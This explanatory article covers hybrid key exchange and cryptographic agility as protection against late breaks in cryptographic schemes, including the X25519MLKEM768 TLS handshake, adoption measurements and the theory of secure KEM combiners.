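# Hybrid cryptography and algorithm replacement as protection against late breaks

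## What is a late break, and what are the two defences against it?

SIKE was a scheme for sending a secret key over an open network, based on a design that researchers had studied since 2011. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by both quantum and ordinary computers. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a program that recovered SIKE's keys on one core of an ordinary computer, an attack they later presented in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) gives running times of under an hour for the smallest version of SIKE and about 20 hours for the largest.

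No one has proved that the public-key schemes in everyday use are secure. Cryptographic systems instead "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them" (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). A late break is a serious weakness found in a scheme after experts have vetted it, a standards body has adopted it or engineers have deployed it. Two practices limit the damage. A hybrid runs two schemes together so that the protected property holds as long as either scheme remains secure. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in a running system without rebuilding or stopping it. Engineers developed both for ordinary computer networks, but both are also relevant to proposals for international AI agreements, in which rival states would check each other's compliance partly through signed and sealed records that must stay trustworthy for years.

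### Theoretical weakening and affordable attack

A cryptographic scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2¹²⁸ basic operations. If a new idea reduces that to 2¹²⁰, the attack becomes 256 times faster and the scheme no longer meets its stated level. The attack as it stands still does not endanger anyone's messages, because a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need around 42 billion years to complete it.

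Other results are even further from practice, because they concern only how the work an attack requires grows with the scheme's parameters. One example is the quantum attack that Anthropic reported in November 2026 on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM, the scheme based on structured lattices that NIST standardised in 2024 for the same job as SIKE. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the work required grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible, but at the smallest size in use the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are themselves out of reach. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. The Review Group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether any improvement will reduce the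 work needed to break the standards themselves.

A full attack is also much easier to check than a small speed-up. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts two findings from July 2026. The attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, runs in a few hours against a weaker version, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. Checking the speed-up against AES, the most widely used cipher, requires a proof, and experts have to make sure that it proves the right theorem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the AES attack applies to a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, and that neither finding currently affects a system in production.

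### What the basic tools guarantee

In a key exchange, two parties who share no secret send each other public messages. Both can then compute the same secret key, but an eavesdropper who recorded every message cannot. X25519 is a widely used key exchange based on a 256-bit elliptic curve.

A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) also gives two parties a shared secret key, but by a slightly different method. The receiver generates a public key and a private key. The sender runs an encapsulation algorithm on the public key to produce a fresh secret key K and a ciphertext c, then sends c to the receiver. The receiver computes K from c and the private key, and the two then encrypt their traffic under K with a fast cipher such as AES. SIKE and ML-KEM are both KEMs.

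The usual test for a KEM is called IND-CCA2. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the one formal definition that suffices for general use. The test is a game in which an attacker receives the public key, a ciphertext c and a string that is equally likely to be the real K or random bits. The attacker may ask the receiver to process any other ciphertexts, including malformed ones. The KEM passes if no feasible attacker can tell which string it was with probability noticeably above one half.

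A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A secure signature scheme guarantees that an attacker who has seen signatures on many messages, even messages the attacker chose, cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Browsers use signatures to identify websites, and computers use them to tell genuine software updates from fakes. Signatures are also the basis of attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its hardware and the software it runs.

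A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements: it must be infeasible to find any two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance), an input that produces a given digest (pre-image resistance), or a second input with the same digest as a given input (second pre-image resistance). Collisions are the easiest of these to find by brute force. With a 160-bit digest, finding a collision takes about 2⁸⁰ random attempts, while finding an input that produces a given digest takes about 2¹⁶⁰. Most signature schemes sign a digest instead of the full message, so a broken hash function can make a signature scheme insecure even if the scheme's own mathematics is sound.

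A commitment is a value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. In a simple version, the committer hashes the data together with a long random string and publishes the digest. Later the committer reveals the data and the string, and anyone can recompute the digest. The commitment is binding if the committer cannot change the data after publishing the digest, and hiding if nobody else can read the data before the committer reveals it.

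A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could show that a number it has committed to is below a legal limit without disclosing the number. The proof must also be sound, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement.

### Why timing matters

Encrypted traffic is easy to copy and cheap to store, so an attacker can record it today and read it once someone finds a way to break the encryption. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), stated on 2 December that adversaries are already doing this. Repairing the encryption does not protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded, because nobody can recall the copies. A break in confidentiality therefore affects every previously recorded message whose contents still matter.

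A forged signature works only if a verifier accepts it when it is presented. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2035 cannot install a false update on a computer in 2030, and the forgeries become useless once verifiers stop accepting the old key. Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, an attacker gains a working attack in 2030, and defenders finish replacing the scheme in 2033. An attack on key exchange would expose thirteen years of still-sensitive traffic, from 2020 to 2033, while an attack on a signature scheme would allow three years of forgery.

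Some equipment would probably need more than three years. The NSA warns that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code that a device's other checks depend on) may be hard to change at any point in the device's working life. If such an algorithm is broken and can't be replaced, the device could keep accepting forged updates until its owner scraps it.

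Signatures kept as evidence are an exception to the rule that signature breaks do no harm to the past. In 2040, an auditor or a treaty inspector may need to check a record signed in 2026. If the signature scheme was broken in 2035, someone could have forged the record in 2036 and backdated it, and the inspector could not detect the forgery from the signature alone. The break also gives a dishonest signer an excuse to disown a genuine record. To rely on the record, the inspector then needs independent proof that it existed before the break, such as a copy that a third party has held since 2026 or a timestamp under a scheme that is still unbroken.

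A late break can weaken both the secrecy of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs and their protection against cheating. Hiding keeps a commitment's contents secret, so a late break may expose commitments that have been on file for years, and old proofs may likewise leak the secrets behind them. Soundness behaves more like a signature, in that a proof a verifier accepted before anyone could forge one remains good for that verifier. Binding has to last until the committer opens the commitment, which could be a long time. A new method for finding collisions doesn't help a committer who has already published a digest, because cheating now requires a second input for that particular digest, which is harder to find. No commitment scheme between two parties can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power, so a designer can protect at most one of the two properties from every possible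 late break.

### Running two schemes at once

*Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) uses "hybrid" to mean running several key exchange algorithms together so that their combined output stays secure as long as at least one of them does. The standard covers TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, and its most widely deployed option pairs X25519 with ML-KEM. Each component produces a secret, and a combiner, the rule that merges the outputs of two schemes into one, feeds both secrets into the session's keys. An attacker who can compute only one of the secrets still cannot derive the keys. Recorded traffic therefore stays unreadable until both components are broken. If one is broken in 2030 and the other in 2045, a recording made today stays unreadable until 2045.

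The great advantage of a hybrid is that it protects a connection even if nobody notices the first break. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were not among them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". Still, for some time a handful of people knew of weaknesses that nearly all operators were unaware of, and a hostile state with the same findings would presumably have told no one. A connection that paired an affected key exchange with ML-KEM had a sound component throughout, even if its operator suspected nothing.

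The protection depends on the two components not failing together. If each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking over the period that matters, and the breaks are independent, the chance that both break is 0.25 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent chance of a single event that defeats both raises the total to about 1.25 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why the Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids whose components have different mathematical foundations. Components with different mathematics can still share other causes of failure. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that if both algorithms use the same insecure random number generator, a leak of its internal state through one endangers the other. The combiner must also be correct, and they caution that the security analysis for TLS does not automatically apply to other protocols.

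### Replacing the scheme that failed

Barker and colleagues describe a computing system's agility as its ability to adopt new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without disrupting operations. Both abilities are necessary, because a system that has added a sound algorithm but still accepts the broken one remains open to a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two parties use a weaker algorithm than the best one they both support.

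Agility helps only after defenders learn of the break, and it requires a replacement that people already have reason to trust. This is part of why NIST kept evaluating KEMs after choosing ML-KEM. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST wanted schemes based on different mathematical assumptions, to reduce the risk that one breakthrough would leave no usable standard. In March 2025, NIST selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. The replacement must also be small enough for the device. At roughly 128 bits of security, a signature takes up 384 bytes with the older RSA scheme and 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standard. A device with no spare memory may be unable to switch, however well its software was designed.

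Replacing an algorithm also takes time. Barker and colleagues observe that cryptographic transitions have historically taken several decades. Urgency makes them much faster, but still not quick. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the new weaknesses are, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining hybrids with agile design because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A hybrid can protect traffic that an attacker recorded before an algorithm was replaced, which agility cannot do. But once one component of a hybrid fails, the hybrid has no redundancy until that component is replaced. The surviving component gives defenders time to make the replacement with some care. How much a system needs of each defence depends on what it protects.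 Secrets that must last for decades need a hybrid from the first day, because a later replacement will not protect the early traffic. A login service whose operator can change keys within a day may manage with agility alone. If nobody can alter a chip's signature-checking code after manufacture, agility is unavailable and any redundancy has to be built in at the factory.

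## How does the X25519MLKEM768 key exchange work?

X25519MLKEM768 is the web's usual pairing of X25519 with ML-KEM, and it uses the middle of the three ML-KEM sizes that NIST standardised. Two documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's protocols, specify it. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (RFC 9954), published by Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron in July 2026, sets out a general method for combining key exchanges. A month later, Kwiatkowski and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of algorithms in RFC 10024.

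### The handshake, message by message

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client (usually a browser) and the server agree on algorithms and keys, and the server proves its identity. The client's first message, the ClientHello, is unencrypted because no key exists yet. It lists the key exchanges the client supports, each identified by a number (X25519MLKEM768 is 4588). It also includes public keys for one or more of them, so the server can answer at once.

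For the X25519 half, the client picks a random secret number *a* and computes *aG*, the result of adding a fixed point *G* on the curve to itself *a* times. The security of X25519 depends on how hard it is to find *a* from *aG*. The public value, *aG*, is 32 bytes long.

For the ML-KEM half, the client picks two secret vectors with small entries, *s* and *e*, and publishes a matrix *A* together with *t = As + e*. Adding *e* turns finding *s* from a problem anyone could solve with ordinary algebra into a hard problem on structured lattices. The vector *t* consists of three polynomials, each with 256 coefficients of 12 bits, for a total of 1,152 bytes. The client sends *A* as a 32-byte seed from which anyone can regenerate it, which brings the public key to 1,184 bytes. The client then appends its X25519 value and sends all 1,216 bytes as a single key share.

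The server first checks that the ML-KEM key is well formed, and ends the connection if it isn't. It then draws a random 32-byte value *m* and encrypts it under the client's key into a 1,088-byte ciphertext. It hashes *m* together with a digest of the client's key to get the first shared secret, *K*. For the X25519 half, the server picks a random number *b*, computes *bG*, and multiplies the client's value by *b* to get the second shared secret, *abG*. Its reply, the ServerHello, carries the ciphertext followed by *bG*, 1,120 bytes in all.

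The client uses *s* to reduce the ciphertext to *m* plus a little noise, removes the noise by rounding, and computes *K* as the server did. It also encrypts *m* again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received, which stops an attacker from learning about *s* by sending malformed ciphertexts. Stebila and colleagues warn that without such protection, an attacker can recover a reused private key in some lattice schemes after a few thousand samples. Finally, the client multiplies *bG* by *a*, and both sides now have *K* and *abG*.

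| | Client's key share | Server's key share | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 32 bytes |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes | 64 bytes |

Nearly all the extra size comes from ML-KEM. X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction, so the dispute over whether to use ML-KEM alone is not mainly about bandwidth.

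### From two secrets to the session's keys

Each side writes *K* and *abG* one after the other and feeds the 64-byte string into the TLS key schedule, the fixed series of steps that produces a connection's keys. The key schedule uses HKDF, a function built from a hash function:

Handshake Secret = HKDF-Extract(salt, *K* ‖ *abG*)

The symbol ‖ means "followed by". In a plain X25519 connection, the 32 bytes of *abG* go into the same slot, and the rest of the key schedule is identical. The client and server then combine the Handshake Secret with a hash of the messages so far to derive keys for the rest of the handshake. They also turn the Handshake Secret into the Main Secret and derive from it the keys that encrypt web pages, passwords and all other application data. Joining the secrets end to end is safe here because their lengths are fixed, provided that an assumption about the hash function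 holds.

*K* comes first for regulatory reasons. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that NIST's rules allow HKDF to take two secrets as input if an approved scheme produced the first. With *K* first, a supplier to the US government needs a certified implementation of ML-KEM but not of X25519.

The client has to send its key share before it knows what the server supports. Schaumann (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Implementation Considerations in TLS*, observes that browsers usually send both a hybrid share and a plain X25519 share, which makes the first message larger but avoids delay. An older server can't simply take the X25519 part out of the hybrid share, because that would use the key outside its intended context. If the server can't use any share the client sent, it requests another with a HelloRetryRequest, which adds a round trip. When only one side supports the hybrid, the two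 normally settle on plain X25519, so the page loads as usual but a recording of the connection is only as safe as X25519.

### What someone with a recording can compute

An eavesdropper who recorded the connection has both public keys from the ClientHello, and the ciphertext and *bG* from the ServerHello. They can also compute the hash of the messages. If the two sides shared no key from an earlier connection, the salt is a constant that anyone can compute, so the eavesdropper lacks only the 64-byte secret.

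Suppose the eavesdropper can break X25519 but not ML-KEM. They recover *a* from *aG* and compute *abG*, which gives them the last 32 bytes. *K* could still be any of 2²⁵⁶ values, and each leads to an unrelated Handshake Secret. They can test a guess by trying to decrypt the recorded traffic, but there are far too many to try.

If only ML-KEM is broken, the eavesdropper recovers *m* from the ciphertext and computes *K*, the first 32 bytes. The recording is then as secure as it would have been under plain X25519, without the protection against quantum computers that ML-KEM added.

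An eavesdropper who breaks both X25519 and ML-KEM can join the two secrets, run the key schedule and read the whole session. They need to repeat the attacks for each recorded connection, because clients and servers normally generate fresh keys every time. If each attack takes a month on an expensive machine, they would have to choose their targets carefully. However, TLS 1.3 does not forbid key reuse, and Stebila and colleagues note that some implementations reuse public keys. Breaking a reused key can help to open several recordings.

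### The certificate is a separate protection

The key exchange gives the client a secret that it shares with whoever answered, but does not establish who that was. To prove its identity, the server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the website. The server then signs a hash of the handshake with the matching private key. Public websites still use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures for this, and the hybrid key exchange does not strengthen them.

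An attacker who can forge those signatures and who controls part of the network can impersonate the website. The attacker completes one valid hybrid exchange with the browser and another with the real website. Because each side now shares keys with the attacker, the attacker can read everything while passing it along. This has to happen while the connection is being set up, which is why Stebila and colleagues left authentication out of their specification.

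Websites have barely begun to replace their signatures with post-quantum ones. Three studies from 2026 found none in use. *Mind the Gap*, by Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, covered 684,494 popular domains; *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* covered the websites and mail servers of 4,665 British organisations; and *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet*, by Dubey and Varshney, covered 32,011 domains.

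Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between visitors and many websites, began supporting certificates based on ML-DSA in 2026 for its connections to those websites. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) describes a downgrade attack that remains possible. If a website also keeps an old certificate for older clients, an attacker can remove the offer of the new one and forge the old one. Cloudflare plans to stop accepting old certificates from websites that it knows support the new kind. In April, Cloudflare (2026) set 2029 as its target for full post-quantum security, including authentication, but on 3 December it moved the target to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

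### The cost in bytes and time

In *A closer look at the performance of ML-KEM*, Ristic (2026) measured performance by running a client and a server on one computer, with 2,000 handshakes per run. All the figures below come from handshakes that used the same type of elliptic-curve certificate.

| Per handshake | X25519 | X25519MLKEM768 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent by client | 302 bytes | 1,478 bytes | 1,176 bytes |
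| Data sent by server | 956 bytes | 2,044 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| Client processor time | 0.252 ms | 0.326 ms | 29% |
| Server processor time | 0.198 ms | 0.240 ms | 21% |

The measured increases are within eight bytes of the difference in key share size given in the specification. The hybrid adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of processor time on either side. An RSA certificate with plain X25519 raised the server's time to 0.705 ms, so a website that switches from an RSA to an elliptic-curve certificate when it adopts the hybrid would reduce its server's workload overall.

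Ristic's test involved almost no network delay, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues timed handshakes with 328,290 real domains. The median handshake took 32 ms with either method. The median difference per domain was zero, and for half of the domains it was within 5 ms either way. Google had earlier reported a 4 per cent increase in the median handshake time of desktop Chrome. The two results are compatible, because 4 per cent of 32 ms is little more than a millisecond, which is too small to stand out from that variation. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran their clients in cloud data centres, so people on slow mobile connections may notice a larger delay.

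Choosing the wrong key share slows a handshake more than the cryptography does. For years, Cloudflare sent websites a plain X25519 share first, and their servers could request a different one. Ahmad and colleagues report that about 52 per cent of connections to the domains they scanned needed a retry. Once Cloudflare tested each server in advance and sent the share that server preferred, retries fell to 3.7 per cent and the 90th-percentile handshake time fell by more than 150 ms.

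Larger messages also expose faults in old equipment. An internet packet usually carries at most about 1,460 bytes of TLS data, so a ClientHello with a hybrid share often needs two packets. According to Ahmad and colleagues, some firewalls and other devices along the route drop split messages, and some servers can't reassemble them. Other servers abandon the connection when they receive an unfamiliar key share, although TLS 1.3 requires them to request a different one. In an earlier Cloudflare study, about 0.34 per cent of servers failed when the hybrid share came first.

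Wickramasinghe and colleagues found far fewer failures. Of the million domains they tried, fewer than 100 had errors that larger messages might explain. That figure may be too low, because they counted dropped and reset connections separately as transport failures, and a faulty firewall could cause both. Even at Cloudflare's higher rate of 0.34 per cent, nearly all servers cope, but 3,400 in a million websites would break. Cloudflare therefore tests each server daily, tries a new setting on a small share of its traffic, and reverses the change if retries increase.

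### From experiment to browser default

Google began testing a hybrid in Chrome in 2016, pairing X25519 with a lattice scheme called New Hope. In 2019 it ran a larger experiment with Cloudflare, in which some connections used a different lattice scheme and others used SIKE, which was broken three years later. None of these pairings became a permanent web standard, but the experiments showed that real browsers and servers could run two exchanges at once.

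Other software adopted hybrids before most of the web did. OpenSSH, the usual tool for administering servers remotely, added an experimental hybrid in 2019 and made a hybrid of X25519 and the lattice scheme Streamlined NTRU Prime its default in April 2022. It changed the default to X25519 with ML-KEM in April 2025. The messaging app Signal added a hybrid of X25519 and Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, in September 2023. Apple added a hybrid of Kyber and another elliptic curve to iMessage in March 2024. Signal and iMessage use their own protocols, so figures for TLS do not include their users.

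Web servers were ready before browsers. Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key exchange by default in October 2022, according to its *2025 Year in Review*, and usage grew rapidly as browsers enabled support. Chrome made a Kyber hybrid the default on desktop in April 2024. Chrome and Firefox moved to the final ML-KEM version that autumn, and Apple added it to its operating systems in September 2025.

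At the start of 2024, about 2 per cent of Cloudflare's TLS 1.3 connections used a post-quantum key exchange, according to *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026). InfoQ (2025) reports that the share of human web traffic using one rose from 29 per cent to about half during 2025. Cloudflare's figure passed 60 per cent in February 2026 and 65 per cent by April.

### How much of the internet uses it

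The latest figures for post-quantum adoption range from under 1% to about 70%, mainly because they measure different things. *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives Cloudflare's figures from 29 September for browser traffic and for its customers' own servers. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on samples of server addresses from across the internet.

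| What the percentage counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser traffic to Cloudflare that uses the hybrid | September 2026 | about 70% | GeekRadar |
| Cloudflare customers' own servers that support it | September 2026 | about 15% | GeekRadar |
| Popular domains with reliable TLS 1.3 that choose it by default | March 2026 | 49.2% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| British organisations' websites that support a post-quantum exchange | Published August 2026 | 44.0% | *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* |
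| British organisations' mail servers that support one | Published August 2026 | 6.4% | *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* |
| Web server addresses that use the hybrid when offered it | Published November 2026 | 9.1% | Haque and colleagues |
| Mail server addresses that use it when offered it | Published November 2026 | 0.5–0.6% | Haque and colleagues |

A visit to a website behind Cloudflare can involve two connections, one from the browser to Cloudflare and one from Cloudflare to the website's own server. The 70 per cent is a share of traffic on the browser's connection, so busy websites count more. In the 15 per cent figure, each server counts equally, regardless of its traffic. GeekRadar stresses that subtracting one figure from the other does not give the share of visits that lose hybrid protection on the second connection. Still, a browser can report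 a hybrid connection while the same data travels between Cloudflare and the website's server under X25519 alone.

The 49.2 per cent is a share of the 684,494 popular domains that completed a TLS 1.3 handshake from all 11 test locations in all three rounds. Wickramasinghe and colleagues started with a million domains, so the 336,919 that chose the hybrid are about a third of the original list. Among the domains included, the share choosing the hybrid rose from 31.3 per cent in July 2025 to 47.4 per cent that November, but growth had slowed sharply by March. None of the domains that had adopted the hybrid later dropped it.

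Wickramasinghe and colleagues estimate that hosting providers manage the encryption settings of 94 per cent of the domains with post-quantum protection, and Cloudflare and Fastly alone account for nearly 70 per cent. More than three quarters of provider-managed domains support the hybrid, compared with fewer than a tenth of those that appear to manage their own settings. Government websites show the same divide. In Canada, Germany and India, fewer than 7 per cent of government domains use the hybrid by default, although all three countries have published transition plans.

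The 9.1 per cent from Haque and colleagues probably understates protection for websites that share an address with others. When they tested domains hosted by Cloudflare by name, about four fifths chose the hybrid. When they tested 11,048 of Cloudflare's addresses without naming a domain, only 437 chose the hybrid, three chose plain X25519, and nearly all the rest completed no TLS 1.3 key exchange. The very low figures for mail are less likely to be a result of the testing method, since the British study also found a wide gap between mail and the web. Across all seven services that Haque and colleagues tested, 43 per cent of successful connections did not support TLS 1.3. The operators of those servers will have to upgrade to TLS 1.3 before they can use the hybrid.

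## When is a combined key exchange as strong as its stronger half?

An eavesdropper who has recorded a TLS connection needs both shared secrets to read it. But some attackers also send altered messages and watch how the receiver responds. This attack works against some combiners even when one component is secure.

*On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a (*k*, *n*)-robust combiner as a construction that takes *n* candidate schemes for a task and performs the task securely if at least *k* of them do. It must also run in reasonable time. A hybrid is the (1, 2) case. Its designer doesn't have to know which candidate is secure, and the other may be arbitrarily bad.

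Whether a key exchange counts as secure depends on what the attacker can do. In *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, Herzberg (2002) shows that the same construction can be robust under one definition of security and fail under another. Two definitions matter for key exchange. In the first, the attacker is passive and sees only the public keys and the ciphertexts. In the second, IND-CCA2, the attacker can also ask the receiver to process any ciphertext except the one under attack.

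Cryptographers prove that a combiner is robust by showing how to turn any attack on the hybrid into an attack on each component. If they can do this, no feasible attack on the hybrid exists while at least one component is secure.

The guarantee is only a minimum, so two sound schemes together may be no stronger than the better one alone. It also doesn't cover reliability. If the two sides compute different keys in either exchange, their combined keys differ too and the connection fails. Harnik and colleagues suggest testing an untrusted candidate by simulating many runs, then using an error-correcting code to handle the remaining disagreements. TLS instead ends the connection if either exchange fails.

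Key exchange is relatively easy to combine because both parties are defending against the same outsider. In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two secrets and the receiver obtains one of them, but the sender must not learn which one and the receiver must not learn the other. Harnik and colleagues proved that no (1, 2)-robust combiner can achieve this if it uses the candidates only by running them as ordinary protocols. If one could, it would work on a candidate that protects only the sender and another that protects only the receiver. Both are easy to build without relying on a hard mathematical problem, so the combiner would give secure oblivious transfer without one, which is impossible. They also found an efficient combiner for three candidates of which two are sound.

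### Why mixing the two keys is not enough

Suppose two KEMs produce keys *k*₁ and *k*₂, carried by ciphertexts *c*₁ and *c*₂. The simplest way to combine the keys is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ:

K = *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂

*KEM Combiners* (Giacon, Heuer and Poettering, 2018) proves that XORing the keys from two KEMs gives a combined key that is secure against passive attackers if either KEM is. Suppose the second KEM is the sound one, and attacker A can distinguish the combined key from random bits. Then attacker B can use A to break the second KEM. B receives a public key, a ciphertext *c*₂ and a string that is either *k*₂ or random. B runs the first KEM itself to get *k*₁, XORs *k*₁ with the string, and gives A the result along with both public keys and both ciphertexts. If the string was *k*₂, A receives the real combined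 key. If it was random, A receives random bits, because XORing a random string with an independent value leaves it random. B repeats A's answer, so it is right exactly as often as A.

Against an active attacker, XOR fails. Giacon and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless KEM that has only two ciphertexts, 0 and 1, both of which produce the same fixed key *k*₁. They pair it with a KEM that may be perfectly secure. The attack has four steps:

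1. The attacker receives the ciphertexts (0, *c*₂) and a string that is either the real combined key or random.
2. The attacker asks the receiver to process (1, *c*₂). The rules forbid only the original pair, so the receiver has to answer.
3. The receiver gets *k*₁ from the 1 and *k*₂ from *c*₂, and returns *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂.
4. The attacker compares this with the string. If they match, the string was the real key.

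With 256-bit keys, the attacker is wrong only if a random string equals the real key, which has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The attacker never broke the second KEM. The rules of that KEM's security game forbid querying the receiver on *c*₂ alone, but the useless KEM let the attacker make an equivalent query.

*X-Wing* (Barbosa, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) points out that hashing the two keys together, as H(*k*₁ ‖ *k*₂), doesn't remove this weakness, because the altered ciphertext leaves both keys, and therefore the hash, unchanged.

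The useless KEM is artificial, but X25519 has a similar property. A sender's public value, which serves as the ciphertext, is 256 bits long, and implementations ignore the top bit. Flipping that bit produces a different ciphertext with the same shared secret. If a designer XORed the raw X25519 secret with ML-KEM's key, the combination would not be IND-CCA2 secure, even though nobody had broken either component.

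Real receivers don't reveal keys on request, so failing the test does not always lead to a practical attack. But a receiver that treated the altered ciphertext as a new session would have two sessions with the same key, and a leak from either would expose both. The designer of a general-purpose KEM can't know which applications will do this.

### Hashing the ciphertexts along with the keys

The repair is to include the ciphertexts in the hash:

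K = H(*k*₁ ‖ *k*₂ ‖ *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂)

When the attacker changes 0 to 1, the input to the hash changes too, and the receiver returns a key unrelated to the original.

Giacon and colleagues proved that this works if H is a random oracle, an idealised hash function that gives an independent random output for every new input. More generally, they require the combiner to be split-key pseudorandom, meaning that its outputs must look random as long as one input key is random and secret, even if the attacker chooses the other.

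Their proof moves from the real combined key to a random one in small steps. It first replaces the sound KEM's key with a random string. An attacker who noticed this could break that KEM. It then replaces the combined key with a random string, which an attacker could notice only by breaking the combiner. The last two steps undo the side effects of the first two, so that the receiver behaves normally again and only the combined key is still random. Each kind of change occurs twice, which gives the bound:

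Adv(hybrid) ≤ 2 × [Adv(sound KEM) + Adv(combiner)]

The advantage, Adv, measures how well the best feasible attacker can tell a real key from a random one. If it is 2⁻¹²⁸ for the sound KEM and far smaller for the combiner, it is at most about 2⁻¹²⁷ for the hybrid. For a random oracle and a 256-bit key, the combiner adds at most the number of hashes the attacker computes divided by 2²⁵⁶, so 2⁸⁰ hashes would add at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶.

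It may not be enough to assume only that the hash function is a pseudorandom function (PRF), a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The combiner F(*k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂, *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂) does process the ciphertexts, but Giacon and colleagues constructed a PRF for which it fails. If the first bit of the key is 1, their function flips *c*₁ before processing it. They pair it with a bad KEM whose ciphertexts, 0 and 1, give keys that differ only in the first bit. Changing *c*₁ from 0 to 1 also changes the first bit of the key, so the two changes cancel out and F gives the same output. The definition of a PRF doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the attacker can't alter the key.

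| Combiner | Passive attacker | Active attacker |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂ | Robust | Not robust |
| F(*k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂, *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂) | Robust if F is a PRF | Robust if F is a random oracle, but not for every PRF |
| H(*k*₁ ‖ *k*₂ ‖ *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂) | Robust if H is a random oracle | Robust if H is a random oracle |
| F(*k*₁, *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂) ⊕ F(*k*₂, *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂) | Robust if F is a PRF | Robust if F is a PRF |

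The last combiner needs the weakest assumption but processes the ciphertexts twice, which takes longer with post-quantum schemes because their ciphertexts tend to be large.

All of these except plain XOR rely on a single hash function or PRF, so a serious break in it could defeat the hybrid even if both KEMs were still secure. Giacon and colleagues consider this acceptable because quantum computers should do only limited damage to functions such as SHA-256 and AES, and longer keys add little overhead. Their preferred combiner reduces this risk by mixing the keys with a cipher such as AES and then processing the ciphertexts with a function such as SHA-256. They proved it secure if either of the two behaves ideally and the other meets the ordinary security standard for its type.

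### Quantum attackers and X-Wing

Someone who records a connection in 2026 and gains access to a quantum computer in 2040 can't send altered ciphertexts to the original receiver. An attacker who already has a quantum computer during the connection can both record it and send altered ciphertexts. The proofs also need more care, because the usual random-oracle argument relies on a list of the inputs the attacker has tried, and a quantum computer can evaluate a hash function on a superposition of many inputs.

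In *Hybrid key encapsulation mechanisms and authenticated key exchange*, Bindel, Brendel and colleagues (2019) developed the theory of hybrids with quantum attackers in mind. They proposed several KEM combiners that closely match the then-current drafts for TLS 1.3, and used KEMs to build a hybrid key exchange with a security proof.

X-Wing is a ready-made hybrid KEM that combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519. If *k*₁ is the ML-KEM key and *k*₂ is the X25519 secret, the formula from Barbosa and colleagues is:

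K = SHA3-256(label ‖ *k*₁ ‖ *k*₂ ‖ *c*₂ ‖ *pk*₂)

The label is a fixed six-byte string, *c*₂ is the sender's X25519 value, and *pk*₂ is the receiver's X25519 public key, included to make it harder to attack many users at once. The ML-KEM ciphertext is omitted, although the general combiner requires it.

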